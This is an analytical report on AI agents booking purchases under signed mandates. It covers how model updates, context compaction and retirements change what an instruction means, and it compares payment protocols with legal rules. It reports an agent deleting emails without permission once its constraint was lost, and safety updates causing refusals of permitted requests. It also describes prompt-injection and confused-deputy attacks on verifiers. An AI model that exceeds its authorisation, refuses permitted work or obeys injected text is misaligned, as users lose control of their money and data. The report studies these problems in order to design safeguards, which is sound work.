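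Zhang and Yang also gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, but the gap between versions barely changed. A longer mandate might therefore reduce the effect of version changes less than one would hope, at least for words that call for an overall judgement. The gaps would probably be smaller in Ana's case, because judging air fares is much less open-ended than judging research.

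### Changes behind the same model name

An operator can change how a model reads an instruction by editing the system prompt. Guo ran the Anthropic models in a program called Claude Code and, in one test, replaced its usual system prompt with a single line. The share of papers that Opus 4.6 would accept fell from 82% to 57%, while all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same. So a company that has tested a new system prompt on one version does not know how it will affect the next. Ana normally doesn't see the prompt or the edit. If the company told its agent to look for the best value instead of the lowest fare, a 290-dollar ticket with a bag might start to count as cheap.

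Providers can also change a model's safety settings or the software that runs it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a model identifier that, according to Anthropic's documentation, always refers to the same configuration and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Some of the model's answers still changed during the study, and it began to refuse two veterinary questions. Refusing is different from interpreting the text, since an agent can decline a purchase that the text authorises. But if a new safety rule stopped Ana's agent from buying non-refundable tickets, she might be left without a flight that her mandate allowed.

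In other cases, one name refers to different models. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they found the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Providers announce some of these changes. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an August update meant to make the model's answers more focused and factually reliable. 9to5Mac reported that the update did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Work or Codex, two other OpenAI products. An agent and a merchant could therefore both have truthfully reported using GPT-5.6 Sol even though their models behaved differently.

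### Conversation that drops out or comes in

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how compaction affects an instruction much like Ana's request about non-refundable tickets. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until the user told it to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction. In a wider set of tests, summaries preserved only 17% of such constraints on average.

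Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted because a summary can also misdescribe the task. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. Software can also repeat a signed mandate to the model word for word at any time, so Ana's sentence would survive compaction, but the agent would read it alongside a summary that nobody had signed.

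A month of watching fares could involve many compactions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents on long tasks started with three rules and had lost about one of them after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. They kept their goal and could re-read their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation, as does Ana's request about non-refundable tickets. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of constraints by having a separate program extract them and attach them to each summary. Such a program would probably preserve her request, but if it misquoted her, nobody could prove it from the signed record.

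Some assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and these can also affect the reading. If Ana asks for help with her household budget on 25 April, the assistant may note that she needs to save money. On 10 May it may apply "cheap" more strictly and choose a flight at five in the morning. She might welcome that, but when she signed, nobody could have known that a question about her budget would affect her flight.

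An agent may also hand part of the work to another program, a *sub-agent*, that receives the signed text without the chat. The signed text alone would not identify the conference Ana meant or include her wish to approve non-refundable tickets. The sub-agent could look up conferences in Lisbon and pick the wrong one.

One of Guo's experiments suggests that the effect of such a partial view is hard to predict. Two versions of Opus rated the same written critiques of papers. The later version's acceptance rate was 17 points higher than the earlier one's when they saw only the critiques, but 14 points lower when they also saw the papers. A company that tested its sub-agent with the full conversation could therefore misjudge how the sub-agent would read the bare text.

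### The date and the offers

Even if the company keeps the same model, prompt and chat, the date and the market will change. Suppose Ana had asked on 12 April for a flight "next Friday". Some people would take this to mean 16 April and others 23 April. An agent that works out the date from its own clock on 10 May would get 14 or 21 May instead. On Kaplan's theory, the agent should count from the date of signing. The software can easily pass that date to the model, because a mandate that expires 30 days after signing has to record when she signed it.

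"The weekend" is harder to interpret. Counting from the date of signing gives 17–18 April, almost a month before the conference. Counting from 10 May gives 15–16 May, which is correct only because the agent happens to be booking in the week of the conference. If it had booked a week earlier without knowing the conference date, the same method would have given the wrong weekend.

The fares on offer affect what "cheap" means. On day 1, a 340-dollar fare was near the top of the range, and few people would have called it cheap. On day 29, it is the lowest direct fare on sale. The ticket qualifies if "cheap" is judged against the other fares available when the agent books. If it is judged against prices on the day Ana signed, the ticket doesn't qualify, and the agent should ask her before buying. She would probably rather pay 340 dollars than miss her conference, which supports the first reading.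 But under that reading, an agent could wait too long and still comply, because its late purchase counts as cheap once every alternative costs more.

### Mandates that outlive their model

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, sets the lifetime of a mandate for an agent acting alone at 24 hours to 30 days. When the user confirms the final purchase herself, the mandate lasts about 15 minutes, which leaves little time for anything to change. Within 30 days, however, a provider can announce that it is retiring a model and then remove it.

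OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. GPT-5.5 was removed on 14 October, 27 days after Jin (2026) reported the plan on 17 September in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*. GPT-5.6 Sol will be next, on 23 December, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), which also quotes OpenAI's plan to keep retiring models that are "two generations back". ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* dates the GPT-5.6 retirement announcement to 24 November in Japan, 29 days before the removal.

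All three notice periods are shorter than the longest mandate, so Ana could sign a mandate before anyone had announced that her agent's model would disappear during it. With 27 days' notice, this can happen only to a 30-day mandate signed in the three days before the announcement, but with 15 days' notice, it can happen to one signed in the 15 days before. If the notice is at least as long as the mandate, the company always knows at signing whether the model will last.

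Companies that use the API, the interface for software developers, get more time. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Preview models may get only about two weeks' notice. OpenAI's current schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, which is still much longer than Ana's mandate. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* notes that developers could still use GPT-5.5 through the API after it left ChatGPT. A travel company can therefore usually keep one model for all 30 days, but someone who relies on an assistant in a consumer product may not be able to.

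The user may not notice the replacement. After an earlier retirement, OpenAI moved old chats to newer models and warned users on a help page that "outputs may differ when you continue them". An agent watching fares for Ana could likewise continue under a new model. Disputes allow more time for a model to be retired. If her complaint reaches an adjudicator in December, the model that read the mandate in April may no longer be available, even through the API.

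### Fixed and moving interpretation

If the reader has changed since Ana signed, someone has to decide which reading counts. Under a *fixed* interpretation, the words keep the meaning they had when she signed, while under a *moving* interpretation they mean what the current reader takes them to mean.

Contract drafters face a similar choice when one document refers to another. An agreement can adopt an airline's baggage policy as it stands on the date of signing, so later changes do not affect the agreement. It can also adopt the policy "as amended from time to time", so each new version applies automatically. Automatic updating suits laws and technical standards that both sides expect to follow as they develop, while a fixed version suits terms on which the parties based their price.

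Agreeing to be bound by a model's current reading is like accepting a policy "as amended from time to time", but it gives Ana less protection. She can compare an airline's amended policy with the old text, but no document records how far a model update has changed the reading of "cheap". To find out, she would have to try sample fares on both versions of the model, and the old one may no longer be available.

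The law limits even written amendments if one side makes them without telling the other. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a US appeals court held that new terms did not bind a telephone customer when the company had only posted them on its website. The customer had no duty to keep checking for changes. The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a seller alter a contract on its own without a valid reason specified in the contract.

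The case for a fixed interpretation is that it protects what Ana agreed to. She may have tried several fares on the April version of the model before signing, and those tests are little use to her if the May version accepts different fares. The company decides when to update its agent, so a moving interpretation would let it widen her instruction without asking her, and a commission on the booking may give it a reason to. The airline also needs certainty. If the meaning kept changing until the dispute, a flight that complied on 10 May could stop complying in September because the bank had installed a new model. Even under a moving interpretation, the meaning should therefore stop changing when the agent books.

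Even under a fixed interpretation, the flights an instruction allows can change over time. If Ana meant "cheap compared with the other fares at the time of booking", a 340-dollar ticket can fail that standard on day 1 and meet it on day 29. A fixed interpretation has to take some facts from the time of signing, such as which conference she meant, and others from the time of booking, such as prices.

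The best argument for letting the interpretation change with the model is that the first reading may have been a mistake. Suppose the April model took "by the weekend" to allow the Tuesday after the conference, and the May model rejects that reading. It would be perverse to hold Ana to the old reading just for consistency. Newer models sometimes judge better. Zhang and Yang measured how clearly each version separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and the separation rose from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations for Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 for Gemma. For Mistral it fell from 0.73 to 0.24, so a company can't assume that an update will correct errors.

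This argument assumes that the old reading was wrong by some standard other than the new model's opinion. Otherwise, the update would have changed Ana's instruction rather than corrected a misreading of it. The natural standard is what the words meant when she signed. English hardly changes in 30 days, so a careful reader in May can still work out that meaning without the April model. The company can therefore switch to a model that is better at finding the meaning without changing the meaning itself.

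This solution works less well for "cheap". A 290-dollar fare is a borderline case, so a version that stops accepting it is not correcting an error. Stating a standard in words does not necessarily keep the cutoff fixed either. Guo told the models that about 30% of papers are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. For vague words, consistency with the version Ana tried matters more, and the company should tell her if an update changes the cutoff.

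The company can look for such shifts before it switches. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls on a fixed set of examples, and OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs. For a mandate already signed, while both versions are available, the agent could book any flight that both accept and ask Ana about flights on which they differ. If it couldn't reach her, it would have to leave those flights alone, and might then pay more for another one or find none within her limit.

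## What force current mandate formats give to free text

The airline may not have to read the word "cheap" in Ana's mandate, so it may never know if her agent gets a new model that interprets the word more strictly than the old one did. Whether the airline must read it depends on the mandate's *format*, the specification that defines its fields and the checks a verifier must run on them.

### Operative, informational and evidential text

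Signed text is *operative* if it can by itself make an action authorised or unauthorised, so a verifier must apply it before allowing the action. It is *informational* if the principal signs it but no verifier has to apply it. It is *evidential* if verifiers ignore it when the agent acts but an adjudicator can use it in a later dispute.

Suppose Ana's agent tries to buy a $380 ticket to Lisbon with a change of planes in Madrid. If the word "direct" in her mandate is operative, the verifier must refuse the payment. If it is informational, the payment goes through, and the word only helps people understand what the mandate was for. If it is evidential, the payment also goes through, but Ana can rely on the word when she asks for a refund. Informational text becomes evidential when someone keeps it and can produce it later.

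A field called "intent" may have no effect on any payment, so it is safer to judge a field's status by what a verifier must do with its contents than by its name.

### A required description

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. In version 0.1, a user who wanted an agent to buy something in her absence signed an *Intent Mandate*. AP2's example mandate contains the description "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", requires the purchase to be refundable, sets an expiry time and leaves the merchant and product code fields empty. The Docs.rs documentation for *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, an independent Rust implementation of the protocol, lists the description as required and explains that an empty field allows any merchant or any product. One test in the package's source code on Docs.rs accepts a mandate that contains only "Buy red shoes" and an expiry date, although the software then assumes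 that the user must confirm the purchase.

AP2's example turns that confirmation off, so the agent could buy without asking again. The description is operative in effect, because the other conditions would allow any refundable product from any merchant and don't mention shoes. But the definition of the field doesn't explain how a merchant should decide whether a pair of shoes is cool, so two merchants could give different answers without either breaking a rule.

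The example has no field for a price. ArthurChiao's technical blog quotes the instructions for a sample shopping agent, which tell it to warn users that merchants will see the mandate and never to include guidance on price. The instructions give no reason, but an airline that knew Ana would pay 400 dollars would be less inclined to offer her a ticket for 300. The sample agent used the price only to filter its recommendations. If Ana's agent had worked the same way, her Intent Mandate could have included "cheap" but would have omitted her most precise limit, 400 dollars.

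### Constraints that code can evaluate

Version 0.2 followed in 2026. It replaces the Intent Mandate with two records. A *Checkout Mandate* covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, while a *Payment Mandate* covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Either record is *open* while it only sets conditions and *closed* once it specifies a particular purchase. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs the open mandates. The agent later signs the closed ones, and verifiers check that these meet the conditions in the open mandates. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards.

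These conditions are called *constraints*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires anyone who defines a new kind of constraint to specify a unique type, a schema (the fields it contains) and an evaluation algorithm. Verifiers must run the algorithm in deterministic code, even if they use a language model for the rest of their dealings with the agent. They must treat any constraint they do not recognise as failed.

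None of the constraints defined in version 0.2 contains a sentence for the verifier to interpret. The constraint for goods lists acceptable product codes and a quantity. In one of AP2's examples, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either a red or a blue style, and one pair of socks. Either pair of shoes passes with the socks, but both pairs together fail, as do shoes without socks. Each product also has a title, such as "Red Style", but the algorithm compares only the codes. If the agent put the title "Red Style" next to the code for the blue shoes, the user might believe she was approving red ones, but the check would accept blue. The titles are therefore informational, although the format requires them and the user signs them.

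A request for "cool red shoes" has to become a list of codes before the user signs. In another sample mandate, the list contains one code, for a gold women's trainer in size 9. In practice, the agent will usually decide which shoes count as "cool", because it assembles the mandate after working out what the user wants. AP2 does not specify how the agent should do this.

Structured fields can be unclear too. The documentation defines the maximum in a price range as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. In a sample mandate elsewhere, a limit of 200 dollars appears as 20000. A program that followed the definition would have to reject 100.50, and a careless one might read it as about one dollar. However, an editor can fix this for every future mandate with one correction, whereas no single correction could fix the meaning of "cool" for all of them.

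### Where a sentence could still go

AP2 has no rule specifically for free-text constraints, but its general rules give some indication of how one would be handled. Suppose a travel company invents a constraint called "purpose" that contains Ana's whole sentence.

If the company supplies no evaluation algorithm, the constraint does not meet AP2's requirements for a new type. Airlines would not recognise it and would have to treat it as failed, without anyone reading Ana's sentence. They would return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the agent could then ask Ana to approve the finished purchase herself. If she was unreachable, no purchase would go through, even if the agent had found exactly the flight she wanted.

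The company could instead supply an algorithm that uses a language model to check whether the flight fits the sentence. This seems to break the rule that validation must happen in deterministic code. Software can make a model's output repeatable, as in the Thinking Machines experiment, but that probably doesn't satisfy the rule, because AP2 contrasts deterministic code with processing by a language model. Even if it did, all the verifiers would have to run the same model in the same way to be sure of agreeing.

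An algorithm that always returned "satisfied" would comply with the rules as written. Ana's sentence would then be included in the mandate but would never stop a purchase, so it would be informational.

Ana's sentence may fit better outside the constraints. AP2 allows new types of mandate with additional fields, and it requires verifiers to check that any value in an open mandate reappears unchanged in the closed one. If her sentence were in such a field, the airline's software would find that the two copies matched, whatever the flight. This check wouldn't help the airline decide whether to sell the ticket, but it would help preserve her exact words for a dispute.

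In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage. Version 0.2 has constraints for the number of tickets and the price, but none for the distance from the stage. The agent could list the codes of suitable seats if the seller has already published them, but there might be nothing to list if the user asked before the tickets went on sale. To deal with this difficulty, AP2 lets a merchant call the user back when, for example, her request doesn't name a specific product.

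### Text that verifiers may ignore

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), developed with Google and announced on 5 March, explicitly separates checked fields from descriptive ones. When the agent makes a purchase, verifiers check the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are descriptive fields that "provide informational context". One of Mastercard's sample requests is for a racket and balls under 300 dollars from a named tennis shop. Code can easily check the shop and the price, but a size given in a descriptive field would not stop the agent from buying a child's racket. The user can also sign a list of allowed items, which would help if each item had a code that fixed its size.

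The announcement is more ambitious. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, gives buying "a specific item in the right size" as an example of what people might delegate, and asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked. If the size appears only in a descriptive field, the record can show that the agent stayed within the budget, but its checks don't establish that the item is the right size. Fourez adds that all parties can use the record to resolve disputes. Descriptive fields might serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover dispute resolution, so it has no rule on whether the wrong size makes a purchase unauthorised.

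*Mandato* includes a purpose string, which a program between the agent and its tools copies into every log record. An auditor can later use these records to check whether an organisation used personal data only for the purpose it had stated, as European data protection law requires. No language model takes part in deciding whether to allow an action. The program denies an action if it finds no valid permission or if a constraint falls outside its narrow language. The purpose string is therefore designed to serve as evidence. The paper acknowledges that an agent can misuse its authority while satisfying every condition, because such conditions "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". Mandato is still under construction, and no test of its authorisation rules has been published.

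*Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026) excludes free text most strictly. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body, and has no official standing. AIDP defines an intent as a structured request, not a natural-language one, that names a verified agent, refers to its authority and declares a limited action. The program enforcing the limits must not authorise an action on the basis of free-text fields.

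AIDP's rule is partly meant to stop agents from using unverified claims to get past a permission check. Suppose an agent with few permissions tells a payment program, "The finance director has approved this." If the program took such claims into account, the agent could trigger a payment it had no right to make. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. AIDP avoids it by having the program consider only permissions it can verify.

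This is a good reason to ignore what an agent writes about its own request, but less clearly a reason to ignore what Ana wrote and signed before the agent began, since the agent can't change her words afterwards. The difference is smaller if the agent drafted the sentence and Ana only approved it.

| Format | Free text | What a verifier does | Status when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.1 | description of the purchase | has no stated procedure for applying it, although nothing else may identify the goods | operative in effect |
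| AP2, version 0.2 | product titles | compares the product codes instead | informational |
| Verifiable Intent | name, brand, colour, size | checks amount, payee and merchant | informational |
| Mandato | declared purpose | copies it into the log | informational, kept as evidence |
| AIDP | any free-text field in a request | must not use it to authorise the action | informational |

Formats also differ in how they treat an unfamiliar field. An AP2 verifier must reject a mandate that contains a constraint it does not recognize. Under AIDP, recipients are supposed to reject unknown elements in the parts that establish identity and authority, but generally ignore them elsewhere. If a company moved Ana's sentence from a new AIDP comment field to an unfamiliar AP2 constraint, words that an AIDP system could have ignored would now stop the purchase.

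### Verifiers that see different parts of one mandate

Even operative text has no effect on a verifier that never receives it. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both use *selective disclosure*, which lets the holder of a signed record reveal some of its contents and hide the rest. Before signing, the software replaces each value that the holder may want to hide with a hash of that value combined with random data. To reveal a value, the holder sends it with its random data, and the verifier recomputes the hash and confirms that it appears in the signed record. The random data prevents a verifier from guessing short values, such as city names, by hashing likely candidates.

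The signature covers the hidden values as well, so two verifiers can see different contents and still both validate the same signature. The airline that sells Ana's ticket might see the list of acceptable flights and its own name among the permitted merchants, but not its competitor's. The card network might see the 400-dollar maximum and the permitted payees, but not the flights. AP2 requires agents to reveal only what a verifier needs for its checks, and the signing software may add dummy hashes so that nobody can count the hidden entries.

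Hiding an entry in a list of permitted merchants is safe, because an airline has permission only if the agent reveals an entry naming it. Hiding a sentence that restricts the agent is unsafe, because without the word "direct" the mandate looks broader than it is. If Ana's sentence were in a field that could be hidden and that no check required, the agent would withhold it under AP2's privacy rule. An adjudicator who later read the whole mandate would see a restriction that the airline had never seen. On the reasonable-reader account, that would be a strong reason to let the airline keep the fare.

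Selective disclosure can also hide a conflict in the instructions. Suppose the only direct flights cost 430 dollars. The airline can confirm that a flight is on Ana's list, and the card network can reject the payment because it exceeds 400 dollars. Each has seen only part of her instructions, so neither can tell that the parts conflict. The agent has both parts and could notice. An adjudicator could too, because a shared hash links the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. But AP2 doesn't define how a bank would automatically get the Checkout Mandate, so Ana's bank might have to ask the airline or the company that runs her agent.

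### Why the designers leave interpretation out

AP2's earlier specification listed misinterpretation of a user's request among the problems it had to solve. The current documentation states the principle behind the solution, that trust in an agent "cannot be based only on interpreting" a language model's ambiguous and probabilistic output. A model asked whether a 290-dollar fare fits the user's request can give different answers depending on the run, the model version and the wording of the question, whereas a merchant and a bank can each check the fare against a price limit and get the same result.

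Security is another reason. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A model that checked Ana's flight would have to read the airline's description of it, and a dishonest seller could add a line telling the model to approve the flight. Ordinary code that compares two numbers can't be attacked this way. A hijacked agent could still make a poor choice, but the constraints would limit the damage.

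Privacy is another argument for leaving the user's sentence out. AP2's designers want to protect people's conversations with their agents, and a purpose text can reveal more than a purchase requires. If Ana had written "get me back before my surgery on Monday", every merchant that received the text would have learned about her surgery.

These arguments make a good case against letting a model's answer release a payment on its own. They are weaker against keeping the sentence as evidence, because a person would read it later with more than a few seconds to decide, and selective disclosure could hide it from merchants until then. The word "only" in AP2's principle would also allow a model to act as an additional safeguard. For example, the agent's software could ask Ana about a flight that met the constraints but seemed to contradict her sentence. Version 0.2 doesn't prevent this, but an airline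 has no duty to check whether it happened.

### Turning Ana's words into fields

The drawback of this design is that the words in Ana's purpose text can affect the airline's decision only if they become fields. Her maximum price, permitted airlines and expiry date fit easily into version 0.2. For "direct", "Lisbon" and "by the weekend", the agent could list the codes of every suitable flight before she signs. The list would settle what those words allow, but it would exclude a flight that the airline added a week later. AP2's constraint on dates would not help, because it limits when the payment takes place, not when she travels.

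Someone could also define a new constraint for the number of stops. Its algorithm might compare the maximum with the number of stops on each flight in the airline's checkout record, if the record includes them. The designer would have to decide whether the limit also covers the flight home, which Ana's sentence leaves open, but later users would then have a clear rule. An airline whose software didn't support the constraint would have to refuse the mandate, so each unusual field could reduce the number of places where Ana's agent can buy.

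"Cheap" is harder to convert. To apply a threshold such as "within 15 percent of the lowest direct fare", an airline would have to know what its competitors charge, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Mandato's permissions suggest a simpler approach. Ana could let the agent buy any ticket up to 250 dollars by itself and require her confirmation for a ticket up to 400. The program would then allow a fare of 210 dollars, send her one of 290 to confirm and refuse one of 430. She would have to be reachable only when a fare fell between 250 and 400 dollars.

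"For the conference" is the hardest, because it gives the reason for the trip and does not describe a flight. The agent can turn it into dates, such as arrival by 11 May and departure after noon on 14 May. If the organisers then cancel the conference, a flight on those dates still satisfies every field, and the airline's software will approve it. A person who read the original sentence would see that Ana no longer had a reason to go.

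A field could cover some of these cases. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent -- environment Constraint Family*, point out that the existing constraints describe the purchase but not its circumstances. Their proposal, another individual Internet-Draft, adds conditions such as whether a venue is open when the agent acts. A similar condition could require that the conference still be on the organisers' calendar. But somebody has to foresee that the event might be cancelled, and the verifier needs a trustworthy source to check. The sentence covers a cancellation, a change of city or a move online without mentioning any of them.

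Nobody yet knows how often people's instructions contain something that fields cannot express. Mandato's evaluation plan includes counting the authorisation needs that fit its language and recording each one that does not, but it has no results yet. The answer probably depends on the task. A company that reorders the same printer paper every month loses little by replacing its sentence with a product code, whereas Ana's trip depends on an event that may change after she signs.

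If the company leaves "direct" out of the constraints and the agent buys the connecting flight through Madrid, every check in version 0.2 can still pass. The airline will have good evidence that it sold a ticket within the limits it was shown. Ana's complaint will be mainly against the company that turned her sentence into fields. If the only record of the sentence is an unsigned chat log, she will first have to prove what her instruction was.

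## How law ranks the parts of a document that disagree

Even if Ana can prove that her instruction said "direct", she still has to show that the word counts against a ticket that met all her structured limits. The law already has rules for older documents whose parts disagree. A cheque states its amount twice, a building contract combines drawings with written specifications, and a treaty may exist in several languages. A hybrid mandate resembles each of these only in some ways, so whether a rule applies to it depends on the reason for the rule.

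### Cheques

Section 3-114 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states have adopted with variations, covers cheques and promissory notes with contradictory terms. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 3-114*, typewritten terms prevail over printed ones, handwritten terms prevail over both, and words prevail over numbers. So a cheque that has "four hundred dollars" written in words and "$4,000" in the box is worth 400 dollars.

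When words and digits disagree, courts prefer the words because people make fewer mistakes in them. One extra keystroke can turn 400 into 4,000, but not "four hundred" into "four thousand". Adams Drafting's *Using Words or Digits to Express Numbers* (2025) describes a 2019 Delaware case in which a licence agreement gave a company "fifteen (30) days" to fix a default. The court gave the same reason for holding that "fifteen" controlled, even though the agreement was not a cheque.

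The rule can be expensive. In a Texas case, loan documents gave the amount as one million seven thousand dollars in words and 1,700,000 in digits. The appeals court held that the loan was for the smaller sum and refused to consider evidence from outside the documents. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency* questions that refusal.

The statute gives no reason for preferring handwriting, but it is probably that the person who wrote on the form by hand was thinking about this payment, which didn't exist when the form was printed.

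The two amounts on a cheque are meant to be the same, so if they differ, one of them is wrong. The rule that words prevail over numbers resolves that kind of error, and it doesn't imply that Ana's sentence outranks her 400-dollar limit. Her sentence asks for a direct flight, which is a separate requirement from the price. If every direct flight costs 430 dollars, her sentence and her limit conflict even though she made no mistake in either. The rule would fit better if her text said "at most four hundred dollars" and the field allowed 4,000. Even then, the words would deserve more trust only if she had chosen them. If the agent generated both, the error could as easily be in the words.

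The part of a cheque that a machine reads need not be the part that prevails in court. Cheque-reading machines have traditionally relied mainly on the digits, which are easier to recognise than handwritten words. A bank can therefore pay one amount and learn later that the cheque was legally for another.

### Specific terms and negotiated terms

Drafters seldom state the same thing twice in a contract on purpose, so courts need a more general way to compare its parts. Section 203 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts provides one for US law. Its first preference, quoted in *Hayward v. Taylor*, is for a reading that gives all the terms a reasonable and effective meaning. The section also gives specific and exact terms more weight than general language, and separately negotiated terms more weight than standardised ones. A court can depart from these preferences if there is better evidence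 of what the parties meant.

According to the Restatement's official comment, people are likely to pay closer attention when they use specific language. A clause that says "deliver 40 chairs on 3 June" probably reflects more thought about chairs than one that promises "all necessary furniture in good time". Negotiated terms get preference for a similar reason. *Tools of Interpretation* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) says that a clause the parties negotiated separately and added to a form contract counts for more than a standard term in the form.

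Ana's limit of "400 dollars" doesn't conflict with the word "cheap", because the agent can look for a cheap fare below 400 dollars. A court first looks for a reading like this that gives effect to both terms, so it wouldn't need section 203's preference for the more exact one. That preference would matter for the direct flight at 430 dollars, but it gives no clear answer there. Faegre Drinker's *8 Rules for Resolving Contract Confusion* (2008) applies the preference for specific terms to two provisions on the same topic. Ana's limit is exact about price and her text is exact about stops, so neither is a more specific version of the other.

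Where the preference does apply, the general term usually still governs whatever the specific one doesn't cover. In Arkansas Judiciary's *Pate v. Goyne*, a dispute over an estate agent's commission, the court cited the first Restatement's rule that specific provisions ordinarily qualify the meaning of general ones. If Ana's mandate required "refundable tickets only" but allowed one named non-refundable fare, every other ticket would still have to be refundable.

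The preference for negotiated terms could favour either part of her mandate. If she typed the sentence herself and the booking app filled in 400 dollars as its default for European flights, her sentence would resemble the clause added to a printed form. If she chose the 400 dollars and the app supplied "direct" from a template, the limit would be the more deliberate part. Her signature covers both parts equally and doesn't show who chose which, so an adjudicator would need another record of how the mandate was written.

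Section 202 of the same Restatement, as reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, gives great weight to the parties' principal purpose if that purpose can be ascertained. An exact term can therefore lose some of its advantage if following it would defeat that purpose. A hybrid mandate has a part written to state the purpose, while most contracts have no such part, or only some introductory paragraphs.

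### Order-of-precedence clauses

Parties can avoid this weighing by ranking the parts themselves. Faegre Drinker advises readers of a contradictory contract to look for an "order of priority" provision, such as one that ranks drawings and specifications. These clauses are useful in construction because different people prepare the documents at different times, so contradictions are hard to avoid. If a drawing shows a wooden door and the specification requires steel, the builder can look up which document governs and order the door it calls for.

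The clause ranks documents regardless of which is right. If the specification has priority and "steel" was a typing error, the builder must still fit a steel door, unless the parties correct the contract or persuade a court to do so. People accept this because having an answer before work starts is often more useful than getting the best answer after a lawsuit.

A hybrid mandate could easily include such a clause, because software can already tell its parts apart. Owners and builders often negotiate the clause in a construction contract, but Ana would probably get hers from the company that runs the agent or from the designers of the format. A ranking that always favoured the company would invite the objections that consumer law already recognises against one-sided standard terms.

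### Letters of credit

In a letter of credit, the two parts are the requirements a bank can check on paper and those it cannot. The governing rules are usually the Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits, published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The current version is UCP 600, which is unrelated to the Universal Commerce Protocol. According to AustLII's *UCP600*, it has been in effect since 1 July 2007 and applies to any credit that expressly adopts it.

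Article 5 of the ICC's text provides that banks deal with documents and not with the goods or services behind them. Suppose a credit requires packing in wooden cases but does not say which document should prove it. The bank's staff have an invoice and a bill of lading, but they cannot inspect the crates, which are on a ship. Under Article 14(h), banks must treat such a condition as not stated and disregard it.

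The ICC adds in a briefing (2022) that it makes no difference which field of the bank's electronic message contains the condition. If the seller sends an unrequested certificate about the packing, the bank disregards that too. A buyer who cares about wooden cases has to make a certificate one of the required documents.

Agent designers might recognise the problem behind this rule. A commentary in the ICC's digital library describes credits that required some fact to be true but seemed to leave the bank to establish it without a document. The ICC added a rule against this to the 1993 version to preserve the principle that the parties deal in documents, not facts. Without the rule, a bank would have to investigate or guess before it could keep its promise to pay.

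Which conditions the rule covers is less clear. Zhang, in *Disregarding Non-Documentary Conditions in Letters of Credit*, concludes that after two decades there is still no consistent interpretation of the rule and no precise account of what counts as non-documentary. The ICC's own statement of standard banking practice also limits the rule. Under paragraph A26, nobody has to prove that the goods are packed in wooden cases, but a required document must not contradict that condition. If the invoice says "cardboard boxes", the bank should treat that as a discrepancy.

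HandyBulk's *UCP 600 for Documentary Credits* reports that, under UCP 600, banks generally disregard "prompt", "immediately" and "as soon as possible" unless a precise documentary requirement goes with them. UCP 600 defines other vague expressions, such as "on or about" a date, which covers the period from five days before the date to five days after.

An airline that receives Ana's mandate is in a similar position to the bank. It can check the price, but it has no document showing that a fare is cheap or that the conference is still going ahead. Paragraph A26 also has a counterpart here, because the airline's own checkout record may show the change of planes in Madrid. If the airline had both that record and her sentence, it could notice the contradiction without investigating.

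However, a bank disregards an untestable condition and pays, while an AP2 verifier refuses if it doesn't recognise a constraint. Each default suits its system's purpose. A seller ships goods abroad because the bank's promise is dependable, and an unprovable condition would undermine that promise. AP2's constraints protect a user who is absent, so ignoring one could allow a purchase she wanted to prevent.

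Disregarding a condition also harms the buyer less than it seems to. Article 4 separates the credit from the contract of sale, as HandyBulk explains, so the buyer can still sue the seller for using cardboard boxes if the sale contract required wooden cases. If airlines ignored the word "direct", Ana would have the same protection only if the word still bound the company that runs her agent.

### Treaties in several languages

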